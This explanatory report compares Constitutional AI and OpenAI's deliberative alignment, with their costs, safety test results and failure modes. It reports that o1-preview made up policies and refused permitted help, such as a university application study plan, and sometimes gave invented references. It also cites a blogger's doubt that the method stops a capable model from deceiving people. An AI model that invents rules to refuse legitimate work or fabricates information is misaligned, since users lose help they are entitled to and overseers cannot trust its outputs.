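Anthropic wrote 16 principles for revising answers and 16 for comparing them. It applied them to 182,831 harmful prompts, 42,496 of them written by people, and produced about 731,000 revised answers and 182,831 comparisons. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, those comparisons would have cost $122,000 if people had made them and $11,000 if a model had. Anthropic still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the principles replaced only part of the human work.

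The model fine-tuned on the revised answers was still more harmful than one trained with RLHF on human judgments of harm. After reinforcement learning, it was less harmful than the RLHF model at a given level of helpfulness and almost never evasive. But the crowd workers who judged the final models were told to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were harmless, an instruction that the workers who supplied the RLHF model's training data had not received. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions, which Anthropic could also have given to those workers.

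The model's criticism was often inaccurate. One prompt was about how to steal from a grocery store, the same subject on which InstructGPT had given harmful advice. The model first revised its answer to say that theft is wrong and to suggest food banks. Its fourth criticism was, for no apparent reason, that talk of breaking the law might be too intense for young children, and the last revision no longer mentioned that theft is illegal. Even so, the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

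After too much reinforcement learning, the model became overly harsh or gave a new stock response, telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in answer to most harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage both seemed to help, although Bai and colleagues judged this by reading examples and did not measure it.

### Deliberative alignment: training answers from a safety specification

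Constitutional AI trains the final model on answers shaped by the principles, but not on the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of the rules. OpenAI argues that models trained only on examples have to infer the rules and often get the boundaries wrong. Kim and Kim's models had this problem when they treated risky words as a reason to refuse.

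OpenAI used the method for its o-series reasoning models:

1. It trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It gives the model a prompt and the relevant part of a safety specification, which people wrote. The model reasons about the rules and answers.
3. A reward model that can also see the specification filters out poor results.
4. OpenAI removes the specification from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the answer. The model has to learn to recall the rules, because they no longer appear in front of it.
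5. The same reward model scores new answers during reinforcement learning.

Nobody writes model answers or reasoning for this process by hand. OpenAI (2024), in its system card for o1, compared that model with GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests, safe responses | 71.3% | 92% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images, safe responses | 99% | 96% |
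| Harmless requests with images answered | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 was safer and refused slightly fewer harmless prompts. With images, it answered twice as many harmless requests but was slightly less safe. These figures compare two finished products, and o1 also had much more training in reasoning, so they don't show how much of the difference came from deliberative alignment or how o1 would have performed if trained on human-written safety answers.

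Learning rules from text can also lead a model to invent rules. OpenAI used GPT-4o to check about 102,000 responses from o1-preview and found 91 (0.09%) in which the model had made up a policy and withheld information because of it. In one, the model refused to help with a study plan for a university application because it decided that helping would be cheating. In another 43 responses (0.04%), it gave information that its own reasoning suggested it had made up, often references it could not look up. These rates are low, but the checker could have missed cases, and the prompts were synthetic.

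By 2025, fine-tuning on model-written reasoning had become common in safety research. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that most methods collect such reasoning and then use SFT, with or without reinforcement learning. *STAR-1* (2025) does this with 1,000 examples. Its developers wrote policies for eight kinds of harm, drawing on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They started with 41,000 prompts, paired them with the relevant policies, and had a model write the reasoning and answers. These are research projects, so they don't show how much human-written safety data the leading developers still buy.

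### Cheap revisions and shared errors

Written principles make changing a policy much cheaper. Suppose a company wants its model to discuss a subject it used to refuse, but 2,000 demonstrations follow the old rule. Having the invented vendor rewrite them would cost about $81,000. With a specification, the company could edit a paragraph and generate 2,000 new answers for about $20. Checking 299 of them at $10 each would add $2,990. The company would have to retrain the model either way.

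One model also applies a rule more consistently than a changing group of annotators. But if the generating model misinterprets a rule, every answer that depends on it may be wrong, whereas a misunderstanding by one annotator in 40 affects only that person's answers. OpenAI's process used the same reward model to filter the training answers and to score the model later, so an error in how that reward model applied the specification could pass both checks.

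Random sampling may not catch such an error. If a misunderstood rule affects one answer in 200, a sample of 299 has a 22% chance of containing no affected answers. The buyer should sample by rule rather than by writer, reading several answers for each rule, including answers to harmless requests that come close to breaking it.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, objects more broadly that when a model helps create its own training data and another model judges the results, a mistake in the initial setup can become more entrenched with each round. People compare the results with their own judgments only after training, when they may catch only the obvious problems. thezvi considers the method good at making a model follow a content policy but doubts that it would stop a more capable model from deceiving people in pursuit of a goal. The doubt about deception is a prediction,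 since the refusal tests measured only how well models followed the policy.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behavior that survives the training back to the base model, so good rules may not remove what a model learned earlier. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that learning from varied cases generalized better than relying on a fixed list of rules, and reduced over-refusal. The model generated those cases itself, but the result suggests a use for a small number of human-written demonstrations that work through borderline requests a written rule does not settle.

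People also have to decide what the principles should be. Bai and colleagues chose theirs informally for research and wrote that a wider group should develop them for real use. They warned that needing less human feedback makes it easier to release a model nobody has observed closely. They still used more than 18,000 human comparisons to evaluate 24 versions of their models.
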